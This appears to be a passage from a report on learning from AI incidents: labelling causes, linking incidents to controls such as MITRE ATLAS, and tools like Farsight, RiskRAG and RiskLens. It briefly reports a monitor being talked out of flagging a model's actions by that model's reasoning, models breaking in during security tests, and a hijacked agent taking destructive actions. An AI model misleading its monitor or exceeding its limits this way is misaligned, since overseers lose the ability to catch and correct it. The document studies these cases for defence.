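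News stories also repeat explanations from people with interests to protect. Richards and colleagues found that when companies commented through journalists or regulators, they often blamed a user or another firm. After a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves. A labeller who accepted this explanation without question would record a mistake by the hospital.

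Language models may be especially prone to accepting the explanations they read. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A confident quotation in a news article could similarly mislead a model that infers an incident's causes from the article.

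For *The Agent Incident Registry*, a second person checked all 487 records and their labels, which cover causal role and mechanism and mark missing information. This check should catch misreadings, but if the public sources leave out the real cause of an incident, both readers will miss it.

A proper test of accuracy would start with incidents whose causes an official investigation had established. Labellers, human or machine, would see only press coverage from before the findings came out, and researchers would compare their labels with the official findings. The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona would be a good candidate. Richards and colleagues describe a study by Macrae that was able to draw 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, from accounts of the crash, largely because regulators had published detailed reports. No one seems to have published such a test for AI incidents,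 so we don't know how often a "potential" cause is right.

Computer security has tests with better evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) evaluates language models as analysts of security incidents. The model receives a description of the scenario, the digital evidence and instructions for the analysis tools. It plans a step, runs a tool, summarises the result and repeats until it can answer the question. A retailer that has kept its logs could use a model this way after its own incident. For someone else's incident, it will usually have only the article, so it makes sense for the retailer to check its own chatbot for every plausible cause.

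## Linking incidents to controls

Suppose the retailer's team has worked out how another company's chatbot probably gave away an account. The team now needs a control, a measure meant to make the harm less likely or less severe. Frameworks recommend hundreds of controls, and news reports often mention what a company did after an incident. The team will have more trouble finding evidence that a particular control would have stopped this failure.

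### Controls taken from published advice

MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy sorts 831 controls into four categories with 23 subcategories. Researchers extracted the controls for *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, research papers and a Californian bill.

| Category | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk registers, the power to veto a launch, protection for whistleblowers |
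| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Input and output filters, limits on what a model can do |
| Operational processes | 295 (36%) | Testing, monitoring after launch, emergency shutdown plans |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Documentation, incident reports, a way for users to appeal |

The other 16 didn't fit anywhere. They included "avoiding hype".

All 831 entries in the taxonomy are recommendations. The researchers didn't start from incidents, and they didn't check whether anyone had tried a control or what happened next. They define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", but they also state that the taxonomy doesn't evaluate effectiveness, so some entries may not be mitigations by their own definition.

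The number of controls in each category mostly reflects how finely each document divides its advice. NIST's Generative AI Profile and a UK government paper on frontier AI together supplied 373 of the 831 controls (45%). Testing and auditing has 127 entries and staged deployment has eight, but the difference isn't evidence that testing works better or that more companies do it.

The list is most useful to the retailer as a reminder of options. A team that had planned to launch its chatbot to every customer at once might notice staged deployment on the list and start with a few hundred. The list is less useful for choosing a fix, because the "risk management" subcategory alone has 125 entries, more than the whole technical category, and most of the source documents are written for developers of the most capable models, not businesses that buy them.

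Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their controls to risks, and those seven supplied 539 of the controls. But a link is of little use when both the control and the risk are vague. One document pairs the control "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which leaves a developer with nearly all of the work still to do. The researchers also tried sorting the controls by risk, but more controls fit a taxonomy that mixed life-cycle stage and target (the technology or the people). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* still describes the taxonomy as a draft.

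### Responses taken from the news

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) approached the problem from the other end, by looking at what people reportedly did after incidents. Their paper, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, uses 9,705 entries from the three general databases: 1,200 from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. Each entry comes with the text of a news article. The method had four steps:

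1. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed every action taken in response to the incident. Its instructions told it not to infer anything the article didn't state.
2. The same model took these lists in batches of 2,000 incidents and proposed categories for each batch.
3. The researchers compared the proposals with MIT's taxonomy by hand. Where a proposal matched nothing in MIT's list, they grouped it with similar ones into a new subcategory.
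4. GPT-5-mini then labelled each entry with up to five subcategories from the extended list.

The model found no response in 2,803 entries. The share was 5% for the AIID, 18% for AIAAIC and 35% for the OECD monitor. The model gave the same answer when an article didn't describe an AI incident, so the OECD figure doesn't mean that a third of the companies in its data did nothing. A formatting fault lost nine more entries, which left 6,893 entries with a total of 23,994 labels.

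The result is the AI Risk Response Taxonomy. It keeps MIT's 23 subcategories and adds nine, seven of them in four new categories.

| Addition | What it covers | Share of entries, by database |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on the system | Switching off a feature, withdrawing a product, pausing use in one country | 19.5–25.2% |
| Legal and regulatory action | Lawsuits, prosecutions, investigations and fines by regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
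| Financial and market measures | Compensation, settlements, removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act, staying silent | 3.3–4.4% |
| Incident investigation (added to MIT's operational category) | Looking for the causes of one incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Training and support (added to MIT's transparency category) | Retraining staff, hiring moderators, helping victims | 10.8–16.5% |

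The nine added subcategories accounted for 36.9% of the labels in the AIID, 37.1% in AIAAIC and 41.9% in the OECD monitor. In each database, more than three quarters of the entries had at least one of these subcategories. So a list of controls built only from published advice leaves out much of what the press reports after an incident.

That isn't necessarily a fault in MIT's list, which covers what an organisation can plan in advance. The new legal category covers what courts and regulators do to the organisation afterwards, which it can't adopt as a control. Some of the other additions subdivide measures MIT already listed, an overlap that Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge. Emergency shutdown, for instance, was already an example under incident response.

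Seven of the eight categories form a track of "constructive risk controls". Denial forms a second track because it blocks the feedback that STAMP treats as essential. Denial received only about 1% of the labels, but that is a poor measure of how often companies responded unconstructively. Silence and delay rarely produce an article, and the constructive track includes lawsuits in which the company may be fighting every claim.

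### Errors in the extraction and the labels

When the researchers checked the extraction step, 86.7% of the statements were faithful to the source article. The check doesn't show how many actions the model missed. MIT's researchers had tried language models for a similar job, but did the final extraction by hand because the models sometimes invented, merged or left out controls. Extracting the actions by hand would have meant reading 9,705 articles.

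Two people independently labeled 300 entries without seeing the model's labels. Their Jaccard index, the share of labels in common, was 0.66. The model scored 0.76 against the first person and 0.81 against the second. It chose exactly the same labels as the first person for 48% of entries and as the second for 55%, while the two people matched each other exactly on 27%.

Neither the model nor the two people received the definitions of the subcategories, only the names. Their decent overall agreement therefore shows that readers interpret a phrase like "System & Feature Restrictions" in roughly the same way, but not that the labels follow the paper's rules. Agreement was much worse for some subcategories. For denial, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.60 between the two people and 0.48 between the model and one of them.

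Individual entries show what can go wrong:

- ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as having killed two of his sons. The entry has a label for a restriction on the system, but the article was reporting that Apple had suspended a different product, its news summary tool.
- The publisher Red Ventures paused AI-written articles at CNET, a technology news site, after errors came to light. That is plainly a restriction, but neither of the two entries on the case has the label.
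- An executive replied to a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you", and staff removed an engineer from the hall. The model extracted both as responses to an AI incident, and labelled the entry as denial.
- Six of the eight "responses" in an entry about phishing were safety tips for readers, such as checking the address of a message.

Errors like these partly cancel out in totals across thousands of entries, but they matter much more to a practitioner who opens one entry to find out what a company did.

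Another problem is that the totals count entries rather than incidents. Air Canada's chatbot appears once in each of the three databases, and the paper counts all three entries. Widely covered cases tend to add more labels than those few journalists noticed, and probably end in court more often too.

### From "What Works?" to "What's Next?"

The first version of the paper was titled *When AI Fails, What Works?* The new title is more accurate, because the study never measured whether any response worked. Popchanovska and colleagues now state this directly and have withdrawn or softened several earlier claims.

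For example, the first version reported a 67% increase in the taxonomy's coverage. That figure was the number of labels in the added subcategories (9,629) divided by the number in MIT's original ones (14,365). It measures how often the press reports events such as lawsuits and investigations. The taxonomy itself grew by 39%, from 23 subcategories to 32.

The first version also said that Air Canada had "fully suspended its chatbot operations" as its main corrective measure. The current version follows the database entries, in which the airline only noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. A retailer looking for a precedent would have wrongly concluded from the first version that a single wrong answer had made a large company give up its chatbot.

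Even the corrected account doesn't establish that Air Canada made the update. Articles describe promises and completed actions in similar language, and the labels don't distinguish between them. For example, CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but in February it was reportedly preparing to start again. An entry based only on the January news would have recorded a response that lasted a few weeks.

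The press is also more likely to report some responses than others. Lawsuits are public and have a named victim, and every user can see a shutdown. A changed system prompt or a new identity check is usually less visible, and a company may have good reason to keep a security fix quiet. The table therefore probably overstates how often companies' responses are legal or financial, and greatly understates how often they are technical.

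Popchanovska and colleagues traced five types of incident through the entries, looking for the failure, any immediate restriction, any lasting change, and any legal or financial consequence. All five entries on lawyers who filed invented cases include court action, with penalties of up to US$31,000, but none includes a change to the AI tool or a new checking procedure at a law firm. One lawyer promised not to use ChatGPT again without verifying the output, and one firm dismissed the clerk who had drafted the filing. Another law firm reading these entries would learn about the penalties but would have to design its own checking procedure.

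The Norwegian case is a rare exception because the coverage mentions a technical change. ChatGPT began to search current news articles when asked for information, which is a specific control that another developer could copy. But the entries don't cover whether it reduced false claims about real people.

### MITRE ATLAS

Computer security has a more direct link between attacks and controls. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that also operates the CVE list of software flaws, maintains a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It has four main kinds of entry:

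- a **tactic** is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as gaining access;
- a **technique** is a way of achieving it, such as prompt injection;
- a **case study** describes an attack as a series of techniques;
- a **mitigation** is a control, which ATLAS links to the techniques it should counter.

A reader can start from a case study, see which techniques the attacker used, and follow each one to its mitigations. MITRE (2026) did this quickly for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act across a user's systems without continuous supervision. Security researchers had found several ways to take control of it. One weakness was that the agent could take destructive actions without approval, even when untrusted text had influenced its decision. MITRE classified the resulting attack as data destruction through an agent's tools. The linked mitigations include asking a person to approve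 such actions, limiting what the tools may do, and restricting their use when the agent is working from untrusted data.

The retailer's team could do the same. Its chatbot can change accounts, so the equivalent control would be to require approval from an employee, or from the customer through a separate channel, before any change takes effect. However, this method won't always produce a control. Three of the techniques in the OpenClaw investigation had no mitigation yet, only the note "Still Under Investigation".

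ATLAS is growing fast. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies and 26 mitigations. An undated page from EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, lists 57 and 35, along with 170 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and many new entries on AI agents. The additions partly fill the gaps that the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found in ATLAS's coverage of agents, harmful content and attacks that combine text with images or sound. Cisco's other criticism, that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and isn't forward-looking, still applies, as it does to anything else built from incidents.

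MITRE's mitigations are still fairly general. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) calls them "technology agnostic abstractions" and argues that somebody has to specify what evidence would show that each one is in place. For example, "Human approval for agent actions" doesn't specify which actions need approval or what the employee should check. The paper proposes dividing the mitigations for each technique into core ones, which directly block the main mechanism of the attack, and optional ones, which add further protection. A weak core mitigation then counts against a system no matter how many optional ones it has. For a hijacked account, a separate identity check would presumably be core and better logging would be optional.

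*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) extends the chain to NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that US federal agencies already use to choose security controls. It works through the threats to four parts of a system (the operating environment, the software platform, the model and the data), because the same control can require different checks in each. Unlike MIT's list, it also discusses residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place. If the retailer adds an identity check, for instance, the residual risk includes attackers passing it with stolen details.

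### Why security found this easier

Security work could build on existing catalogues of attacks and controls. ATLAS borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has published more than 6,300 links between ATT&CK and NIST's catalogue of controls, according to CTID's *Published Projects*. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of controls for misleading refund answers, so those incidents can't be linked to controls in the same way.

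Attacks also suit this treatment because an attacker has to complete a series of steps, and a control that reliably blocks any necessary step stops the attack. When a chatbot misquotes a refund policy, nobody is following a plan, so there are no such steps to block.

ATLAS can also use evidence that a database of harms might classify differently or leave out. All four OpenClaw case studies came from security researchers who found or demonstrated a weakness, and the AIID would probably file most of them as issues rather than incidents. MITRE labels each technique by maturity: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it. Researchers who demonstrate an attack know every step of it, so they have more to publish than a company that has just lost customers' money, and they are usually more willing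 to publish it.

MITRE has tried to get round that reluctance for real incidents with a scheme, launched in 2024, in which trusted contributors exchange anonymised technical data about AI incidents (CTID, 2024). The scheme resembles the confidential reporting that works in aviation, but only contributors receive the data. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, ATLAS also has a practical advantage because security teams can feed it directly into the threat intelligence they already use.

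This work helps with the hijacked account but does little for the wrong refund answer. Kressel and colleagues explicitly leave out fairness, explainability and reliability because these aren't security matters. So the best-developed way of linking incidents to controls doesn't cover discriminatory hiring tools or chatbots that invent discounts, unless an attacker is involved.

The links in ATLAS are also expert judgements. MITRE's maturity labels grade the evidence that an attack works, but they don't cover the evidence for the mitigation listed beside it. Older parts of security have the same difficulty. CTID's *Blog Posts* describe a project to measure how well defenders detect attacks, because a chart of the techniques they cover doesn't show how well they cover them.

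### Evidence that a control works

To claim that a control works, a team would need to show that:

- someone put it in place and it is still there;
- it stops the original failure when the team recreates the same conditions;
- it stops close variations, including those an attacker tries after discovering the control;
- harm per use falls once real people use the system, without an unacceptable loss of useful service.

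A news report of a response seldom establishes even the first of these. MIT's list and MITRE's links don't try to.

Popchanovska and colleagues suggest following up the responses they labelled to see whether similar incidents recur, how long the harm lasts and how quickly the system recovers. This would be worth doing, but the comparison could easily mislead because companies tend to take the most drastic steps after the worst failures. In an invented example, 30 of 100 companies that withdrew a feature had another incident, compared with 10 of 100 that only apologised. Withdrawal would look harmful, but the companies that withdrew features might have had more dangerous products to begin with. Researchers would have to compare incidents of similar severity and count recurrences in a way that doesn't depend on press coverage.

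Some better evidence exists. The most direct comes from Anthropic's replays of its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests, because the researchers changed one condition at a time. The results satisfy the second condition above and part of the third. They also show why a control's name is a poor guide to its effect. The same reminder of the task's limits worked far better on Claude Mythos 5 when it came immediately before an action than when it came a few turns earlier.

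Retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up documents before answering, is the best-known control for false answers. The first version of Popchanovska and colleagues' paper summarises research in which retrieval reduced hallucinations compared with a model alone. But the benefit depends on the quality, coverage and timeliness of the documents, so retrieval alone wouldn't solve the retailer's problem with outdated policy pages.

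Evidence about harm in the real world is harder to get, and the clearest example in this area comes from outside AI. Identity theft complaints fell after US states required companies to report data breaches. Researchers could estimate the fall because only some states had such laws and because someone was already counting complaints. Most AI harms have neither a comparison group nor a reliable count.

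A company can often get better evidence from its own product. Suppose the retailer checks 500 random refund answers and finds 10 wrong, corrects the policy pages, then checks another 500 and finds two wrong. If the correction had made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. Customers might have asked easier questions in the second period, so running the same questions through the old and new versions of the chatbot would be a better test. The team should also count the answers that helped, because a chatbot could avoid misquoting the policy by refusing to discuss refunds.

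A sample of ordinary conversations won't capture account hijacking, so the team has to stage the attack. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's partners have written guidance and code for doing this, and that the first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. A chatbot that resists a fixed script may still fail against a person who adapts, so the team should also have a skilled tester who knows about the new identity check try to get round it.

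## Judging whether a past incident applies to a new product

Staging an attack takes time and skill, so the retailer's team can do it for only a few of the thousands of recorded incidents. The team first has to judge which incidents are relevant to its own chatbot. Transferability is the term for whether a failure in one setting is good evidence about the risks of another system.

Industry is a poor guide to whether a past incident applies to a new product. The Amazon warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent and the refund chatbot both work in retail, but the chatbot can't fail the way the robot did because it doesn't handle objects. The robot's designers could learn more from two plane crashes that killed around 300 people, in which a system meant to stop the aircraft from stalling relied on one sensor that gave false readings. *Incorporating Failure Knowledge into Design Decisions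 for IoT Systems* (Anandayuvaraj, Thulluri and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that used the crashes to inform the design of warehouse robots, where the equivalent mistake is to give a robot a single collision sensor.

### What has to carry over

Tang and colleagues, who built the matching tool RiskLens, suggest using a past incident to ask which circumstances enabled the failure, whether the new product shares them, and what would prevent a similar outcome.

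Suppose a bank's support chatbot let a fraudster who gave a stolen date of birth change a customer's account details. If a retailer's new chatbot accepts the same proof of identity and can make the same change, the incident applies to it, even though the industries differ. The incident hardly applies to a chatbot that can only look up delivery dates.

An incident that doesn't apply to a new product can still be worth reading about. If the retailer's team dismisses the bank's case because its own system sends a code to the customer's phone, the team has learned that the code protects against a known attack and should be slow to drop it for convenience.

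Incident records often lack the details needed for this judgement. *The Agent Incident Registry* compared its own fields with those of other databases and found that the others didn't consistently require the full combination needed for an AI agent: its role, its autonomy, what its tools could do, how the problem got in, whether a guardrail worked, and the evidence for all this. A team has to treat a missing detail as unknown, not as a difference between the two products.

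### Farsight and matching by text

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the AI Incident Database's founding paper, describes how product managers would search the database. A manager planning a recommender system for children would find the database's first incident, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and would write product requirements to prevent a recurrence. This works only if the manager thinks to search and uses the right search terms.

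Farsight, a tool from Google, brings the incidents to the designer instead. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, designed it for people who build an application by writing a prompt for a language model. It works in four steps:

1. A model turns each of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
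2. The program does the same with the user's prompt and measures how close it is to each report.
3. Two cut-offs sort the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant.
4. A warning symbol shows how many reports are relevant, and a side panel lists up to 30 headlines.

A separate part of Farsight uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it could affect and how it could harm them.

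The warning symbol treats the number of similar reports as a sign of risk, so uneven press coverage skews it. Text matching also tends to find reports on the same topic rather than reports of the same failure. In an invented example from Wang and colleagues, a teacher writes a prompt for giving feedback on essays, and the panel returns articles about AI in education, mainly about students who use AI to cheat, which isn't a risk of her tool. Similar wording works better for matching a new report to an incident already in the database, the task Russo and colleagues studied, because two reports of one event usually share names and details.

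Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 people at Google. Each person first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then considered a tool that detects toxic text, using either Farsight, a lighter version without its interactive diagram of harms, or a written guide assembled from existing resources. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average in the last task than in the first. Those who had used the lighter version listed 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer.

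A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. Seven raters scored the study's 989 harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores didn't differ significantly between the aids. But the raters barely agreed (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The study also doesn't show that incidents helped. Both versions of Farsight combined incidents with machine-written uses and harms, and no group saw either alone. Users rated the incident panel lower than the other features. Some said its articles weren't relevant. For a maths tutor, for example, it showed general articles about chatbots making things up. Others didn't want to stop and read outside articles. Users also didn't always recognise a relevant article. For the toxicity detector, the panel often showed a report about bias in software that detects sentiment,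 and some people saw the connection at once while others overlooked it.

### RiskRAG and incidents in a risk report

Rao and colleagues, who compared model cards with recorded harms, place Farsight among several tools that help designers imagine risks. Two others, AHA! and ExploreGen, generate possible harms or uses and don't retrieve real incidents. The same research group also built RiskRAG (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which drafts the risk section of a model card using 2,672 existing model cards and 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

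RiskRAG takes a description of a model and retrieves the model cards and incidents with the most similar descriptions. GPT-4o rewrites their contents as short descriptions of risks, drops or adapts those that don't fit, and links each one to a likely use of the model. Suggested controls come from the model cards. Risks rank higher if they affect more uses or came from an incident. For example, "violates privacy rights by disclosing sensitive personal data" outranks "replicates inherent biases in data" because the first had already caused recorded harm.

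Many incident records don't name the model, so RiskRAG links them to models that do the same task. For example, a glitch that made ChatGPT produce nonsense also counts as evidence about other text generators. This is a generous standard for applying an incident to other models. In one case, the tool warned that a model could create misleading images, although the model could only take images as input.

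RiskRAG recovered 75% of the risks that developers had written on popular model cards when it drew on ten similar cards. Only 20% of its suggestions matched a risk on the card, but a manual check of ten cards found that most of its suggestions were relevant risks the developers had left out. This test covered risks from model cards, so it doesn't show how well the tool chooses incidents.

In the first of two user studies, 50 developers compared a RiskRAG report on one model with an ordinary model card for another. Their task was to email a manager and make the case for using the model in hiring. Of the developers, 74% preferred RiskRAG. They rated it 4.08 out of five for clear advice on reducing risks, against 3.08 for the model card. The rating closest to transferability was relevance to the use in question, on which RiskRAG scored 4.27 and the model card 4.04, a difference that could be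 due to chance.

In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company, then reconsidered after reading either kind of report. Most participants in each group again preferred RiskRAG (58% of developers, 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals). After reading its report, 82% of developers changed their choice, compared with 76% after reading the model card. For designers, the figures were 70% and 62%. Both groups also wrote better reasons for their choice after reading the RiskRAG report, according to three of the paper's authors, who scored the answers. Media professionals showed no significant improvement.

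The study can't show that anyone chose a better model, because Rao and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer. It also provides little evidence about retrieving incidents. All participants, including those who read the ordinary model card, saw a short account of a relevant incident that the researchers had selected. For the speech-to-text models, the incident involved a system that had invented violent language during pauses. So participants never had to decide whether an incident applied, and the difference between the groups came from the rest of the report.

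### How RiskLens scores an incident

RiskLens compares incidents with products on each of eight features, as well as on their wording. It covers 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. GPT-4o assigns each description one value per feature, such as "finance" for the application domain.

To learn which matches matter, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs, each made up of one product and one incident. It scored every pair from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including contextual relevance, factual accuracy and exploitability. They averaged the six ratings, rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, and trained a model to predict it with this formula:

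score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature and 0 if they don't. Each *β* is the weight the model learned for a match. The similarity of the two texts, *s*, has a weight βₜ of 0.503, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

| Feature | Example values | Weight | A match multiplies the odds by |
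|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | Language model, computer vision | 1.178 | 3.2 |
| Application domain | Healthcare, finance | 1.058 | 2.9 |
| Scale of operation | Individual, enterprise | 0.940 | 2.6 |
| Deployment setting | Web app, mobile app | 0.859 | 2.4 |
| Output type | Generation, classification | 0.762 | 2.1 |
| Target user group | Professionals, general public | 0.650 | 1.9 |
| Model class | Transformer, convolutional network | 0.632 | 1.9 |
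| Interaction modality | Text, voice | 0.489 | 1.6 |

The last column uses odds, which are the score divided by one minus the score. Suppose an incident scores 0.10 and matches the product on neither technology type nor application domain. Its odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. If it matched on both and nothing else changed, the total inside the brackets would rise by 1.178 + 1.058 = 2.236. This would multiply the odds by e^2.236, or about 9.4, raising them to 1.04 and the score to 0.51.

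A score of 0.51 predicts that GPT-4o would give the pair an average rating of about 3 out of 5. It doesn't mean a 51% chance of harm, because the formula doesn't measure how often the failure happens.

The formula also has problems when applied to the bank's chatbot. One of the six rating criteria was whether the application domains matched, so the large weight on that feature partly reflects the question GPT-4o was asked. An incident from another industry has odds 2.9 times lower than an otherwise identical one from the same industry. Matches on other features can make up the difference, and probably would for the bank's chatbot. More seriously, none of the eight features records whether a chatbot can change accounts. The bank's chatbot and one that only looks up balances could match the retailer's on the same features, and only the text comparison could distinguish them.

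After scoring the incidents, RiskLens shows the user the top five. A language model then writes a scenario for each, rates its likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggests controls. The user can change the ratings. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the controls would work.

### The results and who judged them

The first test used 50 products that the model hadn't seen in training. RiskLens and a simpler program, which ranked incidents only by the similarity of their text, each chose five incidents per product. GPT-4o compared the two lists position by position without being told which program had produced which. Four of the 250 pairs were identical. In the other 246, GPT-4o picked the RiskLens incident 212 times, or 86.2%.

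Tang and colleagues then compared only the top recommendation for each of 150 products from the 20 months after the training data ended. GPT-4o chose RiskLens in 128 cases (85.3%). The learned weights seem to have lasted reasonably well even though the products had changed a good deal, with autonomous agents rising from 1% of the collection to 18%.

Some of RiskLens's choices are sensible. For Fryda, a digital wallet that stores receipts, it found an incident in which users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, could see other people's private conversations and account details. The products are very different, but a wallet that showed customers each other's data would do similar damage. The simpler program suggested a dispute about the images Adobe used to train its Firefly model. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens found an incident in which researchers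 used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, while the simpler program suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous challenge.

RiskLens did worse with Out Of The Blue, a business intelligence service that prompts companies to act quickly. RiskLens suggested an incident about ChatGPT using conversations as training data. GPT-4o picked the simpler program's suggestion, an incident in which an insurer's system had denied people care, because both products feed automated judgements into important decisions. Features like "output type" can easily miss that resemblance.

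The main weakness of these results is that GPT-4o supplied the features, the training labels and the final verdicts. If GPT-4o gives too much weight to shared technology, RiskLens learns to do the same, and GPT-4o then judges the results favorably. The 86.2% therefore mainly shows that training a program on GPT-4o's relevance labels makes GPT-4o more likely to judge the program's results favorably.

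In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related bias. They trained small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the three large models judge the small ones. When GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, each favoured the small model trained on its own text, giving it a win rate about 24% to 28% above the average of the two judges' rates. There was almost no such effect between GPT-4o and Llama. The parallel with RiskLens is loose, because RiskLens selects existing incidents and has no writing style for GPT-4o to recognise. But RiskLens learned directly from GPT-4o's scores, which is a closer link than training on its text.

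Tang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human judgement. One of them judged 50 randomly chosen pairs and a second verified the answers, which matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases (a kappa of 0.71). This check supports the result more than its small size suggests. If GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in about 86% of those pairs too, and every disagreement went against RiskLens, the human judge would still have preferred it in 72%. However, the judge was one of the tool's creators, and a verifier who sees the first answer isn't an independent rater. Judgements from two or three outsiders who build products would have been more convincing.

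The comparison was also easy to win, since the competing program suggested an Alexa dare to an email company. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared RiskLens with complete tools such as Farsight. They didn't ask a language model to choose from the whole collection, because the text was too long for the model available at the time to read at once. The model could have reranked a shortlist, which they mention as a possible extension. The retailer's team would also want to know whether RiskLens beats an hour of keyword searching by someone who understands the chatbot.

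Preferring one incident to another doesn't show that either is useful. If both lists omit the most important precedent, this test can't detect the omission.

### The user study and the 13 extra features

Tang and colleagues also watched 21 people use RiskLens, mostly graduate students and researchers familiar with AI. Each chose or invented a product, drew a plan for assessing its risks, explored the recommended incidents and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity, completeness and confidence. One participant said that "at first my judgment was just like a gut feeling", but that the descriptions and sources made it possible to justify a rating.

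The study had no control group, so the improvement may have come from having a second try. People who spend up to two hours thinking about a product's risks will probably like their later plan better, with or without a tool. Participants also rated their own work, and nobody independent checked whether the revised plans were better.

The participants' objections are more useful than their ratings. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent wouldn't apply to a company that already had its users' consent. Others wanted the tool to consider the country, vulnerable users and existing safeguards. Tang and colleagues turned these comments into 13 more features, including failure mechanism, and retrained the model. They also rewrote GPT-4o's judging criteria to reflect the same concerns. GPT-4o then preferred RiskLens to the simpler program in 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%).

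The rise from 86.2% isn't good evidence that the features helped, because the tool and the test changed at the same time. GPT-4o now had instructions to look for considerations that the new version included and the simpler program didn't. To separate the two effects, Tang and colleagues would have to run the original version under the new criteria. Chance alone would also produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, even if all the comparisons were independent.

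The new features measure the right thing, but the model gives them modest weights. A match on failure mechanism multiplies the odds by 1.4, compared with 2.3 for deployment setting, so whether both products are web apps matters more than whether they could fail in the same way. Also, because a new product hasn't failed yet, GPT-4o has to guess its failure mechanism from a short description.

Simple matching works particularly badly for safeguards. If a fraudster got past an identity check on the bank's chatbot and the retailer's chatbot has no such check, the two differ on that feature and the score goes down, even though the retailer is in more danger than the bank was. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that recording a safeguard doesn't show whether it would interrupt a particular failure, and they leave that judgement to people.

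### What would show that such tools prevent harm

None of these studies followed a product after launch, which is typical of the field. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found only four publications in its review that directly discussed whether a tool was effective. It warns that people can find a tool easy to use even if it doesn't change how they develop AI.

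The warehouse experiment by Anandayuvaraj and colleagues came closer, because it measured decisions. The researchers gave 21 computer engineering students eight design choices and a budget. Seven students had no preparation, eight read two design guidelines, and six read the same guidelines with the stories of the failures behind them. The three groups made similar choices, but students who had read the stories mentioned safety more often when explaining theirs. They also wrongly treated minor parts of the warehouse as critical more often than students who had read only the guidelines, perhaps because the stories were frightening.

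The groups were so small that the study could have missed a small or moderate effect on decisions. But the students had an easier task than the retailer's team, because the researchers had already picked stories that fitted the choices. If a well-matched story changes what people say more than what they do, better matching alone won't prevent much harm.

Researchers could run an inexpensive test on products that later had a recorded failure, giving the tool only what people knew at launch and checking whether its top five results included an earlier incident with the same cause. They would also need to test similar products without a recorded failure, to see how often the tool raises the same warning for them. RiskLens's test on later products had suitable dates, but it measured GPT-4o's preferences rather than what went wrong with those products.

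A second test would give every team the same prototype with deliberately planted weaknesses, such as a refund chatbot with an outdated policy page and a weak identity check. Some teams would use the matching tool, and others would spend the same time on a keyword search or a risk framework. Testers who didn't know which method each team had used would count the weaknesses it had fixed and the useful features it had needlessly removed. This would show whether incidents change a design, which the user studies don't measure.

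Showing that the tool reduces harm in real use would take a much larger trial. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of products have a certain failure each year and the tool halves that rate. Researchers would need about 2,300 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that hosts chatbots for thousands of shops could run such a trial, and it would know how many conversations each chatbot had.

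## From one recorded failure to a control and a test

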